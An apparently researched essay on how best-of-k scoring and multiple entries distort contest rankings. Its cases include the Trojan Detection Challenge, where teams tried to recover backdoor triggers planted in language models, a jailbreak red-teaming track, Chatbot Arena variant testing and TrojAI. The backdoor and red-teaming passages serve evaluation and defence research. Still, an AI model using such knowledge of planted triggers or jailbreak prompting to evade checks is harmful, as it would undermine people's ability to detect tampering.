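It could lower the combined score, however. Each guess accounts for a twentieth of its target's REASR, so a guess that fails to produce the target lowers that score by up to 0.05. To make up for this, the guess would have to raise the target's recall by the same amount, which means adding a total of 0.5 to the best-match scores for the ten true triggers. A random sentence would rarely do that. A contestant who couldn't find the planted triggers therefore did best to collect many strings that produced the target and submit the twenty that covered the most possibilities.

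### What the teams scored

Maloyan and colleagues report the following results for the smaller model. All the named methods are search programs that repeatedly adjust a string to make the target more likely. The organisers supplied PEZ, GBDA and UAT as baselines. The last column is the mean of the other two.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ (supplied) | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
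| GBDA (supplied) | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| UAT (supplied) | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.218 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.577 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – | – |

REASR accounts for almost all of the difference between good and bad entries. It contributes 0.4935 of the winner's combined score of 0.577, or 86%, and recall contributes the remaining 0.0835. The winner beat GBDA, the best supplied baseline, by 0.491, and 95% of that lead comes from REASR. Random sentences would have earned a combined score of 0.07 to 0.085 from recall alone, about the same as the supplied baselines, even if none of them had produced the target.

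Maloyan and colleagues report that most participants reached a REASR close to 100%, so it did little to separate them. A team with a REASR of 0.97 and a recall of 0.17 would score 0.570, beating a team with a perfect REASR and a recall of 0.13, which would score 0.565. Small differences in recall could therefore decide the order near the top, although all the recall scores there were close to chance.

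Estimates of the score expected by chance differ slightly. Maloyan and colleagues say that random sentences would score between 14% and 17%, because short runs of words match by accident. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, estimate about 14% to 16% for random inputs and say that no competitor scored above 17%. Maloyan's thesis gives 14%. The winner's 0.167, or 16.7%, is within the first range, just above the second, and 2.7 percentage points above the thesis's figure.

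If 0.14 is the right figure for chance, the winning strings probably did resemble the planted triggers slightly more than random sentences do, because a gap of 0.027 is probably too large to be sampling noise. If the best-match scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across the 800 true triggers, the standard error of their average would be about 0.004 if the scores were independent, and about 0.011 if the scores for each target's ten triggers were perfectly correlated.

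But even this would be weak evidence that the team found triggers. If the whole gap came from perfect matches and every other trigger scored 0.14, the team would have recovered about 25 of the 800, or 3%. Straznickas and colleagues say that no participant correctly identified the planted triggers, so any gap more likely came from guesses that matched the triggers' style slightly better.

### Why optimised strings can score below random sentences

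The supplied baselines had access to the model, but they all had lower recall than random sentences because they searched for strings that produce the target, and such strings need not look like English. The planted triggers were mostly ordinary sentences, and BLEU gives credit for the common words and phrases that ordinary sentences share.

The trigger about Magic Leap can illustrate this. It has ten words. Consider the unrelated ten-word sentence "She spent a lot of my time discussing old films". It shares the words "a", "of" and "my" with the trigger, and the pair "of my". With the smoothing method that adds 1 to the counts for longer runs, its BLEU score is

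$$\left(\frac{3}{10}\times\frac{2}{10}\times\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{8}\right)^{1/4}=0.17$$

Now suppose that a search program finds a ten-word string that contains "magic leap" but otherwise has nothing in common with the trigger. This string has the two most distinctive words of the trigger in the right order, and would be a real clue to an investigator. Yet it shares only two words instead of three, so it scores 0.15. If it contained "magic" but not "leap", it would score 0.11. (The contest may have used another smoothing method, so the resemblance between these numbers and the published scores is a coincidence.)

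Optimised strings often contain few common phrases. Straznickas and colleagues print examples from another part of the contest that mix word fragments, stray punctuation and several languages, even though the team had added a term to make them more fluent. The phrase "of my" is less likely to occur in such a string than in a random sentence. Twenty such strings also help less than twenty sentences would, because an extra guess can raise the best match only if it overlaps with the target.

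This explanation fits the supplied baselines and ARCA, which had the lowest recall even though it produced the target far more often than the baselines did. It doesn't explain why the winning team's strings scored 0.167, since those strings came from the same kind of search.

The difference may come from where the search began. Straznickas and colleagues found that the search ran much faster when it started from a known trigger for another target, even an unrelated one, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. Each step replaces one token, so a string reached in three steps is still mostly the planted sentence it started from. That sentence comes from the same collection as the unknown triggers. A set of such strings should therefore have about the same recall as random sentences in the style of the known triggers, and it did. There seems to be no published test of this explanation,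 which would require comparing the same program's recall from different starting points.

Another entrant's experience is consistent with this. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes an early version of Suri's program that started every search from a row of exclamation marks and had a combined score of about 20 out of 100. Starting from known triggers raised the score to about 30. It rose to 56 after he added newly found triggers to the starting points and ran the search for longer. His recall was about 13% near the end of this work, so nearly all the improvement came from REASR.

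### How entrants chose their twenty guesses

A program that could find working triggers could find far more than twenty for each target, so contestants had to choose which to submit. Two of them published their methods.

Maloyan and colleagues describe a two-stage filter meant to suit the scoring function. The first stage dealt with REASR. Some triggers worked during the search but failed when the model processed them in batches, because of small differences in how computers round numbers. The filter therefore retested every trigger in batches and removed the failures.

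The second stage, which dealt with recall, compared each trigger with the ones already on the list for that target and dropped it if the edit distance to any of them was below a threshold. Dropping a near-duplicate barely lowers recall and frees a slot for a different trigger.

The filter is cruder than the greedy method because it checks only that the guesses differ and doesn't estimate how much each would add to the score. A guess can differ from all the others and still have nothing in common with any plausible trigger. Maloyan and colleagues don't report recall with and without the filter, so their results don't show whether it helped.

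Suri did the opposite and rated each trigger separately, by how probable it made the target. He had noticed that the known planted triggers made their targets extremely probable, so he kept searching after he had twenty working triggers for a target and submitted the twenty with the highest ratings. Recall rose from around 13% to 16%, and REASR fell slightly.

A three-point gain in recall adds at most 1.5 points to the combined score, and Suri says his total didn't increase by much. He finished 9th of 26 on the smaller model and 7th of 16 on the larger one. If his REASR was still about 98% after the change, his combined score would have been about 57, compared with the winner's 57.7. This comparison is rough because some of his scores may come from the practice phase, which used a different model.

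The rise to 16% also only moved his recall from just below the range for random sentences to within it. Triggers with a strong effect on the model may resemble the planted ones more closely, or they may just contain more ordinary English, which would also raise BLEU. Suri changed the length of the search and the selection rule together and reports a single before-and-after comparison, so his result is consistent with either explanation.

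The two methods correspond to the two ways of building a list in the earlier translation experiment, where choosing for variety gave a much better best-of-four score than rating each translation separately. The same result would be natural to expect here, though no one seems to have tested this by applying both methods to the same pool of triggers. The data for such a test have been available since December 2023, when the organisers released the hidden triggers and the scoring code (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*).

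Contestants could also compare selection rules during the contest. The practice phase lasted 98 days and allowed five submissions a day, so a team could have obtained up to 490 scores. Mazeika told contestants that the final phase would have new triggers and targets, and that each team could make five submissions, of which only the last would count. A team could therefore reuse a selection rule from the practice phase, such as a minimum edit distance, but not the guesses that had scored well.

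### Whether anyone could have found the planted triggers

Recall scores may have been low because the task was close to impossible, rather than because of the scoring rule. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, takes the contests as evidence that it is hard to reconstruct the actual triggers with existing search methods.

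The main difficulty was that the model had many unintended triggers, strings that produce a target although nobody planted them. On their own computers, Straznickas and colleagues got the model to produce every target without identifying the planted triggers. Someone who knows only the target can't distinguish an unintended trigger that produces it reliably from the planted one.

An unintended trigger can make the target even more probable than the planted one does. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at known planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. In the final model, it stayed at only about 33% of them and moved from the rest to nearby strings that made the target more probable. In the practice model, it stayed at 5.5%. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually move away from a planted trigger even if it finds one. This also limits what Suri's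 ranking could achieve, because many unintended triggers would rank above the planted ones.

Maloyan and colleagues tried several other search objectives, hoping to find one that favoured planted triggers over other strings, but none did. In the practice models, the search easily found strings that scored better than the planted triggers on each objective. Such strings were somewhat harder to find in the final models, but the planted triggers were still not consistently the best-scoring strings in their neighbourhood.

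The incentives also suggest that difficulty was the main problem. Recall had the same weight as REASR, and nearly all of it was still available. If the winning team had recovered one planted trigger in ten, with everything else unchanged, its recall would have risen from 0.167 to 0.25 and its combined score from 0.577 to about 0.62. That would have been a very large lead, since most participants had a REASR close to 100%. Contestants therefore had a strong incentive to look for the real triggers, and several tried. They chose among unintended ones because they couldn't find anything better.

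This doesn't prove that the task was impossible. The search would have stopped at a third of the planted triggers in the final model if it had reached them. That is about 270 of the 800, assuming the hidden triggers were similar to the known ones. But the search had to find them among a vast number of other strings. Straznickas and colleagues say they aren't claiming that reverse engineering was impossible, and suggest that tools for studying a model's internal workings might help. They hadn't managed to use such tools themselves, because the organisers had trained the model to resist standard searches, and this training obscured the changes the trojans had made.

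*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* studies trojans that respond to a topic, such as any mention of fruit, instead of an exact phrase. It suggests that these triggers may be easier to recover, because the model probably has to detect the topic in an intermediate step that an investigator can look for. The 2023 contest used fixed phrases, so its results provide little evidence about topic triggers.

Outside a contest, finding the exact phrase would probably be harder still. Contestants knew every target, had 200 examples of triggers and could compare the altered model with the original. A defender who receives a suspicious model may have none of these advantages. Maloyan and colleagues add that it may be possible to plant trojans that nobody can find without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, though researchers had demonstrated this only for toy models. But a defender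 may not need the exact phrase. Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to tell whether someone has tampered with a model, which the contest didn't test.

Nobody recovered the planted triggers because doing so was infeasible, but the scoring rule explains why this failure appeared on the leaderboard as a recall of 0.167 instead of zero, and why one set of unintended triggers could score higher than another. If recall had required an exact match, the account of Straznickas and colleagues implies that every team would have scored zero or nearly zero. The ranking would then have depended on REASR alone, and the organisers would have had no graded measure of partial progress. But the recall measure they used gave random sentences about the same score as the winner, so it didn't detect any progress either.

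### The rule against artificial variety

The same contest had a second track, called red teaming. Contestants received a list of 50 harmful behaviours and a model trained to refuse them. For each behaviour, they had to submit 50 different prompts to make the model comply. The organisers explicitly scored both how often the prompts succeeded and how diverse they were.

A diversity score is easy to inflate, since random text makes any two prompts look different. To prevent this, the organisers changed the combined score before the contest opened so that diversity counted in proportion to the success rate and random inputs would score low. They also checked the results by hand. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that they selected the top ten teams by automatic score, then used manual scores to decide the final ranking. Three members of the organising team labelled each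 prompt in a random sample of 500 from each of the ten teams.

There was also a rule that contestants "must not intentionally boost the diversity metric in an artificial manner", with adding random text to the start of a prompt as the example. bbussmann (2023), in *Boosting the diversity metric*, a post on the contest's forum, asked what "artificial" meant. The entrant described three possible methods:

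1. Run the same program from 50 different random starting points.
2. Run it 50 times and steer each run away from the prompts already found.
3. Use a program that explicitly maximises both the quality of the prompts and the distance between them.

No reply appears in the thread. The question is hard because each method produces more variety than the one before and none of them adds meaningless text. The third resembles the programs that choose varied forecasts or translations, whose designers consider variety a legitimate goal. An organiser could reasonably allow all three, or object to the third because it optimises the metric directly.

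The organisers had a similar problem with another rule, which required prompts to make the model produce harmful behaviour "mostly from scratch". After discussing it with participants, they decided that "mostly" would be too hard to judge fairly, and Mazeika proposed deleting the word.

The trojan track had no diversity score, but recall still rewarded variety. Filtering out near-duplicates before submission has much the same effect there as bbussmann's second method.

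## Several answer slots and several final entries: how contestants divide their bets

Few contests allow as many as twenty guesses, but smaller numbers are common. Some contests also let a team submit two complete entries and keep the better result, so the team can spread its bets within each question, across whole entries, or both.

### Five structures per RNA molecule

RNA is a chain molecule that folds into complicated shapes, and predicting the shape from the sequence is still an unsolved problem. In 2025, Kaggle hosted a contest on it that attracted more than 1,700 teams. Lee, He and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*. Teams submitted programs that had to produce five structures for every hidden molecule. The organisers compared these with the structure found by experiment, using a best-of-5 score.

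Their similarity measure first lays the predicted structure over the true one as closely as possible. It then gives each matched unit of the chain credit according to its distance dᵢ from its true position:

$$\text{sim}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}$$

L is the length of the chain, and d₀ is a distance that grows with L. For a chain of 100 units, d₀ is about 3.5 ångströms, so a unit that is 3.5 ångströms out of place gets half credit and one 7 ångströms out gets a fifth. A total above 0.45 means the overall fold is right.

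The final ranking used 20 molecules whose structures became available only after teams had submitted their programs.

| Predictions | Average score |
|---|---|
| trRosettaRNA server (one structure per molecule) | 0.438 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.464 |
| Eigen | 0.543 |
| odat | 0.562 |
| john | 0.578 |
| Best contest team on each molecule | 0.670 |
| Tree search, built after the contest | 0.630 |
| RNAPro, built after the contest | 0.648 |

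Eigen, odat and john were the top three teams. The sixth row shows the score from picking the best team for each molecule, which nobody could have done without knowing the answers. That score is 0.09 higher than the best single team's because different methods worked on different molecules. On one large bacterial RNA, Eigen's deep-learning program scored only 0.204, while the programs by john and odat, which searched for a known structure to use as a template, scored 0.703 and 0.746. A contestant with access to both methods would have had good reason to give each a slot.

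Lee and colleagues describe how two programs built after the contest filled the five slots. The tree search ran two deep-learning programs and john's template program, which gave it 15 structures per molecule. It always kept one particular structure from each of two of these programs, then added three more, one at a time, using a score that rewarded distance from the structures already chosen and penalised distance from the two fixed ones. This is the greedy method with a safeguard against choosing structures that are different only because they are implausible.

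RNAPro used a simpler method, building one structure from each of the five highest-ranked templates, so its structures differed only as much as the templates did. It scored slightly higher than the tree search, but the underlying models also differed, so this doesn't show that its way of filling the slots was better. Both scores probably overstate how well the programs perform, because the tree search used scores on the final test molecules as guidance, and Lee and colleagues say that RNAPro still needs a blind test.

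It is harder to measure how much having five slots helps. The trRosettaRNA server returned only one structure per molecule, so Lee and colleagues also compared it with the first structure from each of the other methods. It still ranked consistently below the top contest programs, so its low position was not just a result of having fewer guesses. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the other methods lost by being limited to their first structure. This is easier to examine in CASP, the long-running expert contest in structure prediction, because its *RNA Predictions Analysis* offers one ranking for the structures that teams designated as number 1 and another for their best-scoring structures.

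### Two attempts at an ARC puzzle

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Only an exact match counts. In the first Kaggle contest on these puzzles, programs had three attempts at each test grid, and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that the winner solved 21%. The second version of the benchmark allows two attempts because some puzzles are ambiguous, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The benchmark's designers also gave people two attempts when checking that humans could solve the puzzles, so the extra attempt doesn't favour machines.

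Two attempts distort an exact-match score much less than five slots distort a graded one. Random guesses are worthless, since even a three-by-three grid with ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. Generic answers score nothing either, so a program should submit its two most likely candidates.

A second attempt can at most double a program's score if the program puts its likelier answer first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score in the 2025 contest as 24.03%, so the winner's first-guess accuracy was at least 12% if it ordered its attempts this way. The runner-up scored 16.53%, so the second attempt could in principle have decided which of the two won, but only if they had gained very different amounts from it.

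### Two entries and one result

Kaggle also let each RNA team choose two of its programs as final entries and ranked the team by the better one. This differs from the five slots because a single program is scored on all 20 molecules.

Suppose two entries are equally good on average, and their final scores vary around that average because of luck. Let A and B be the two scores, measured in standard deviations from the average, with correlation r. The better score is

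$$\max(A,B)=\frac{A+B}{2}+\frac{|A-B|}{2}$$

The first term averages zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the difference A − B has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), and its average size is that number times √(2/π). Half of this is the expected gain:

$$E[\max(A,B)]=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}$$

| Second entry | Expected better score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Equally good, correlation 0.9 | 0.178 |
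| Equally good, correlation 0.5 | 0.399 |
| Independent but 0.2 worse on average | 0.470 |
| Equally good and independent | 0.564 |
| Equally good, correlation −1 | 0.798 |

A second entry that is independent of the first can be up to about 1.1 standard deviations worse than it and still add more than an equally good entry that has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. If a team in the RNA contest didn't choose its final entries, Kaggle automatically took its two programs with the highest public scores. These were probably often two versions of the same program, which would make them a poor pair.

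Extra answer slots are worth much more than extra entries when luck is independent from question to question. If σ is the standard deviation of the score on one question, a second independent guess on every question raises the average score by 0.564σ, however many questions there are. A second entry helps less because the better entry is chosen by its average score, where most of the luck has already cancelled out. The gain over n questions is then 0.564σ/√n, or about 0.13σ for 20 questions.

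Entries can still differ a lot if they disagree about something that affects many questions at once, or if, as in one basketball forecasting contest, a few questions determine most of the score.

### Opposite bets on a basketball final

In Kaggle's March Machine Learning Mania, entrants forecast the annual American college basketball tournament, a knockout in which 63 games count toward the score. They give each team's probability of winning every possible game, and Kaggle scores the games that are played. The penalty for a game is −ln p, where p is the probability the entrant gave the actual winner, and the final score is the average penalty. An entrant who gives a team a 95% chance and sees it lose has a penalty of 3.0 for that game, compared with 0.7 for someone who said 50%.

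Lopez, in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, describes how he and his partner, who won the first contest in 2014, use their two allowed entries. The entries differ only in their forecasts for the final. One gives every team in the left half of the draw a 100% chance of winning the final, and the other does the same for the right half. One entry is therefore certain to have no penalty for the final, while the other is ruined. In simulations of the 2014 tournament, this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest. Lopez admits that the strategy does seem disingenuous.

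Scores are so close together that a perfect forecast of one game can move an entry up many places. An honest forecaster who thinks the final is a toss-up receives a penalty of 0.69 for it, which adds 0.011 to the average over 63 games. In the 2015 contest, Arfa's team came 79th of 341 with a score of 0.480, while the median was 0.489 (Arfa, 2015). Removing the penalty for the final could therefore have moved a median entry into the top quarter. Correctly predicting an upset helps even more. Avoiding a penalty of 3 lowers the average by 0.048, almost as much as the 0.050 gap between the median and the winner in 2015.

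One entrant in 2014 took this further and submitted many copies of the same forecast under different names, each with a different upset marked as certain. The copy that picked Mercer to beat Duke was right and finished ahead of Lopez and his partner, who won only because Kaggle disqualified that entrant. Lopez estimated that even one upset pick would have raised their chances from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15, but they have chosen not to make such picks.

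These bets make the average result worse. One team that Lopez followed picked upsets and finished third in 2016, then was heading for the bottom 15 two years later. Arfa advised later entrants to "gamble more", and observed that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had adjusted their predictions for a few games by hand.

### Optimising the chance of a prize

Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest, was more systematic, as he explained in a Kaggle interview reproduced in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, and combined them to simulate 10,000 leaderboards. He then tried many pairs of forecasts drawn from his model's range of plausible probabilities, and submitted the pair that finished most often in the top five, which won prizes.

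He estimated that his best honest forecast would have had a 15% chance of a prize, compared with 25% for the chosen pair. Some of the increase must come from having a second entry, so the difference overstates the benefit of departing from his beliefs. Both figures also depend on his model of the competitors, which he fitted to the 2015 entries. The model predicted the fifth-place score for 2017 well, but not how many other entrants would do well. His win is weak evidence for the method, because Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports more than 440 competitors, and with a 25% chance of a top-five finish, luck could have played a large part. Battelle, his employer, reports that he acknowledged this.

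The contest's scoring rule is proper, meaning that honest probabilities give the best expected score. But Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that honest reporting is the best strategy only if the organiser pays every forecaster according to their score. When only the top scorer gets a prize, a forecaster can often improve their chance of winning by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

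A contest on a single event shows why. Suppose you think the event has a 60% chance of happening, and your only rival has reported 65%. If you report 60%, you win only if the event doesn't happen, which you consider 40% likely. Reporting 66% raises your chance of winning to 60%, because you then win if the event happens, even though 66% has a slightly worse expected score under the same scoring rule.

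With two entries, you could report 64% and 66% and be certain to win. Against a large field, you could report 0% and 100%, and nobody could beat you. You wouldn't need to know anything about the event. Lopez's two entries do this for the final, although he still needs good forecasts for the other 62 games.

### Testing many models and publishing one

In all these contests, the organiser knows how many guesses or entries each team had. But a developer can also test several models privately and publish only the best result. If N models are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, the best score is higher than a typical one by the following amounts.

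| Models tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

This selection effect differs from spreading guesses within a question because each model still gives one answer per question and has no reward for covering several possibilities. If a developer retested only the winning model on new questions, the part of its lead that came from luck would disappear. But if the RNA organisers scored the same programs on new molecules, the bonus would return because every program would get five chances again.

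Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, became the best-known case. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of decided votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for unreleased models in Arena battles from January to March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

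They then tested how much a developer could gain. In the first of two experiments, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Both ratings had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a developer can still benefit from it. On Kaggle, two identical entries would get the same score because they would answer the same questions. On Arena, each copy gets its own prompts, opponents and voters, so submitting the same model twice gives a developer two nearly independent chances at a high rating.

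The second experiment used two versions of a larger model, each of which did well on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. If the margins are 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference between the versions as well as luck.

The simulations in the same paper are less convincing. A summary reports that testing 10 variants raises the best rating by about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. By the table above, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. The margins in the experiment with identical copies imply that voting luck produces a standard deviation of only about 11 points, so most of either simulated gain would have to come from real differences in quality among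 the variants.

### How much of the gain is luck

The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, made much the same criticism, replying that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of variance. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the same simulation, adds that the simulation only took the maximum of random draws and didn't use Arena's rating model. Singh and colleagues describe simulated battles with ratings fitted to them, so the two accounts disagree about what the simulation did. On either account, the choice of variance would largely determine the result.

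An 11-point gain is plausible if the variants are identical. With 50 tests it implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is reasonable for 3,000 votes. But developers usually test variants that differ. Let the true ratings have standard deviation τ and the voting luck have standard deviation s. If both follow normal distributions, the best observed rating among N variants exceeds the average by

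$$c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$$

where c_N is the number in the second column of the table. The share of this gain that is real is τ²/(τ² + s²). With ten variants, τ = 20 and s = 10, the best variant appears to be 34 points above average. It really is about 27 points better on Arena's measure, and the other 7 points are luck. Only those 7 points would disappear with fresh votes.

Arena's operators consider the real part of the gain a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena votes measure what users want. But a variant can also rate highly because it suits Arena's voters without being more useful elsewhere, and fresh votes from the same population wouldn't reveal this. In April 2025, for example, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison,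 2025). They added the openly available version to the leaderboard and said they were changing their policies.

Singh and colleagues also object that developers had unequal opportunities to test variants. If one developer tests many variants and another tests only one, the first can rank higher even if its models are worse on average. Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had capacity for, that a policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that larger companies tested more models because they made more of them. Singh and colleagues found no sign that academic laboratories knew of the option, but the absence of academic entries is weak evidence about what they knew.

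Besides letting developers pick their best score, private testing gives them prompts from the battles their models take part in, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased their number of variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### What Arena changed

Before the dispute, Arena added a model to the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. So the votes that led the developer to choose a model also counted towards its published rating. In its reply, Arena said it planned to label such ratings provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

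LMArena (2025) published a broader policy in September. It labels the rating of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes, though it sets no threshold. How much luck this removes depends on whether the old votes stay in the rating. If they do, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 old ones would cut the luck in half, and the rest would fade slowly.

Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes rules for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score. These rules address the kind of mismatch that occurred with Llama 4.

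They don't stop a developer from testing several unreleased variants and choosing among them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, still explicitly allows this. A developer can withdraw an unreleased variant during the test, and Arena shares the results of completed tests only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on variants and permanent publication of every result. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the operators' first response missed this point, because the unpublished scores would also help people judge how reliably a company makes good models. Without those scores, leaderboard readers can't tell whether a model's rating is the only one its developer obtained or the highest of 27.

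## Detection and auditing tests: when several guesses are legitimate

Extra guesses usually raise a score without showing that the contestant knows more. But a best-of-k score can measure something real when a lucky guess matters as much to the person relying on the test as it does to the contestant. This happens under three conditions.

1. The user has a cheap checker, such as a programmer's unit tests.
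2. One success is enough to do harm. A person trying to get dangerous help from a chatbot doesn't need a good average, so the chatbot's developer should count the attacker's best attempt.
3. Several distinct truths exist and the user must find them all. An inspector who has to list every fault in a machine needs at least as many guesses as there are faults. This justifies a longer list, but not a rule that ignores false entries, because somebody has to investigate them.

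The user must have a way to check the guesses without the answer key. An organiser can always pick out the best guess by looking at the key, but that doesn't show that anyone without it could.

### Working triggers and planted triggers

In trigger recovery, it is easy to confuse whether a string makes the model produce the target with whether somebody planted that string. Anyone who has the model can check the first by running it, so twenty candidates of which one works are nearly as useful as the working one alone. Running the model doesn't settle the second, because unintended triggers work too, so a defender with twenty candidates can't tell which, if any, the attacker chose.

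The 2023 contest scored these two questions the wrong way round. It used the best of twenty guesses to measure resemblance to the planted triggers and the average of all twenty to measure success at producing the target, though contestants could check only whether a string produced the target. Averaging did little harm, since contestants could discard strings that failed. Taking the best guess did more harm because it hid the fact that nobody had found the planted triggers.

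A partial checker for planted triggers may be possible. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* compared the planted triggers of five models with other strings that had similar effects. It added a harmless instruction to each string, or changed a few characters, and measured how much the effect on the model changed. The planted triggers kept their effect better. The added instructions distinguished them from the other strings with an AUC of 0.90, and the character changes with an AUC of 0.84. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen planted trigger above a randomly chosen other string, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

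These figures are rough because they come from only five planted triggers. No single cutoff would have worked for all five models. After the added instructions, the effect of one planted trigger changed by 73%, while the effect of another model's unplanted strings changed by only 28% on average. The user may also need to know what kind of trojan to expect, because the same paper treats a *large* change after an added instruction as the sign of a planted trigger in a second set of models, whose triggers produce fixed phrases.

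### How other detection contests score answers

The 2022 predecessor of the contest used image classifiers, and one of its tasks was to find the small patch that activated each trojan. Entrants submitted one mask per model, marking where they thought the patch was (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). The score was intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover. If the true patch has 25 pixels and an entrant marks those and 25 others, the score is 25/50, or 0.5.

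Entrants could still hedge by marking several places, but this doesn't pay if the places are equally large and don't overlap. Marking m places earns 1/m when one of them is right, so the expected score is the average of their probabilities. That can't exceed the probability of the likeliest place. (If the candidate places overlap, a compromise mask can do better than any of them, like the generic answer M in the earlier example.)

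The winner scored 28.4%, compared with 6.6% and 5.5% for two existing methods. Entrants did much better on the other tasks, which had their own rankings. The best team at separating trojaned models from clean ones had an AUC of 0.9998, and the best team at identifying the trojan's output was right for 98.6% of models. Detecting a trojan and identifying its output were therefore much easier than locating its trigger in these small image classifiers. A combined score like the one used in 2023 would have hidden this difference.

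TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, required a single probability per model that it contained a trojan. The main score was at first cross-entropy, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). This is the −ln p penalty from the basketball contest, which is infinite for a wrong answer given with certainty.

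Each detector gives one number per model, so the score can't take the best of several guesses. But cross-entropy had a different drawback. The early detectors were reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and learned to clip extreme values. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of models but always reports 0.9999 or 0.0001. Its average penalty is 0.46. Clipping the reports to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the penalty to 0.24, and clipping them to 0.95 and 0.05 lowers it to 0.20, although the detector is no better at telling models apart. Such clipping is legitimate, since 95% is the detector's actual accuracy, but it wasn't the skill the programme wanted to develop.

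The programme eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector orders the models. A detector that gives every trojaned model 0.51 and every clean one 0.50 has a perfect AUC. AUC is fine for comparing methods, but someone with one suspicious model would learn little from a score of 0.51.

Teams could still make multiple attempts by resubmitting a detector roughly every 12 hours, or about 60 times a month. The main results table showed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, according to a guide from NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that teams could improve their scores by trial and error on the same hidden models. The organisers therefore kept another set of models in reserve to measure how much of a team's performance came from overfitting.

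A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, scored strings by their effect on the model, not by their resemblance to the planted trigger. Each team submitted one string for each of five models (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The organisers appended each string to every question in a private set of 2,300, and another model rated how harmful the answers were. The score was the sum of the five average ratings. A string could therefore do well without resembling the planted trigger, and could in principle outscore it. Running the model is enough to test whether a string works, and averaging over so many questions leaves one lucky response with almost no effect on the score.

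### A limit on wrong guesses

Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022) allowed several guesses but penalised wrong ones. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, including personal details such as phone numbers. In the final round, entrants received the openings of 1,000 passages from a model's training data and had to reproduce the next 50 tokens of each exactly. They submitted a single list of guesses for the whole set, ordered from most to least confident. They could guess several times at one passage and not at all at another. The score was the number of correct guesses before the 100th wrong one.

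Entrants therefore have to weigh a second guess at one passage against first guesses at all the others. Suppose an entrant thinks one continuation of a passage has a 50% chance of being right and another has a 20% chance. The second belongs on the list only after every guess, for any passage, that has a better than 20% chance. An entrant who submitted twenty guesses for every passage would get at least 19 of each twenty wrong and reach the limit by the sixth passage.

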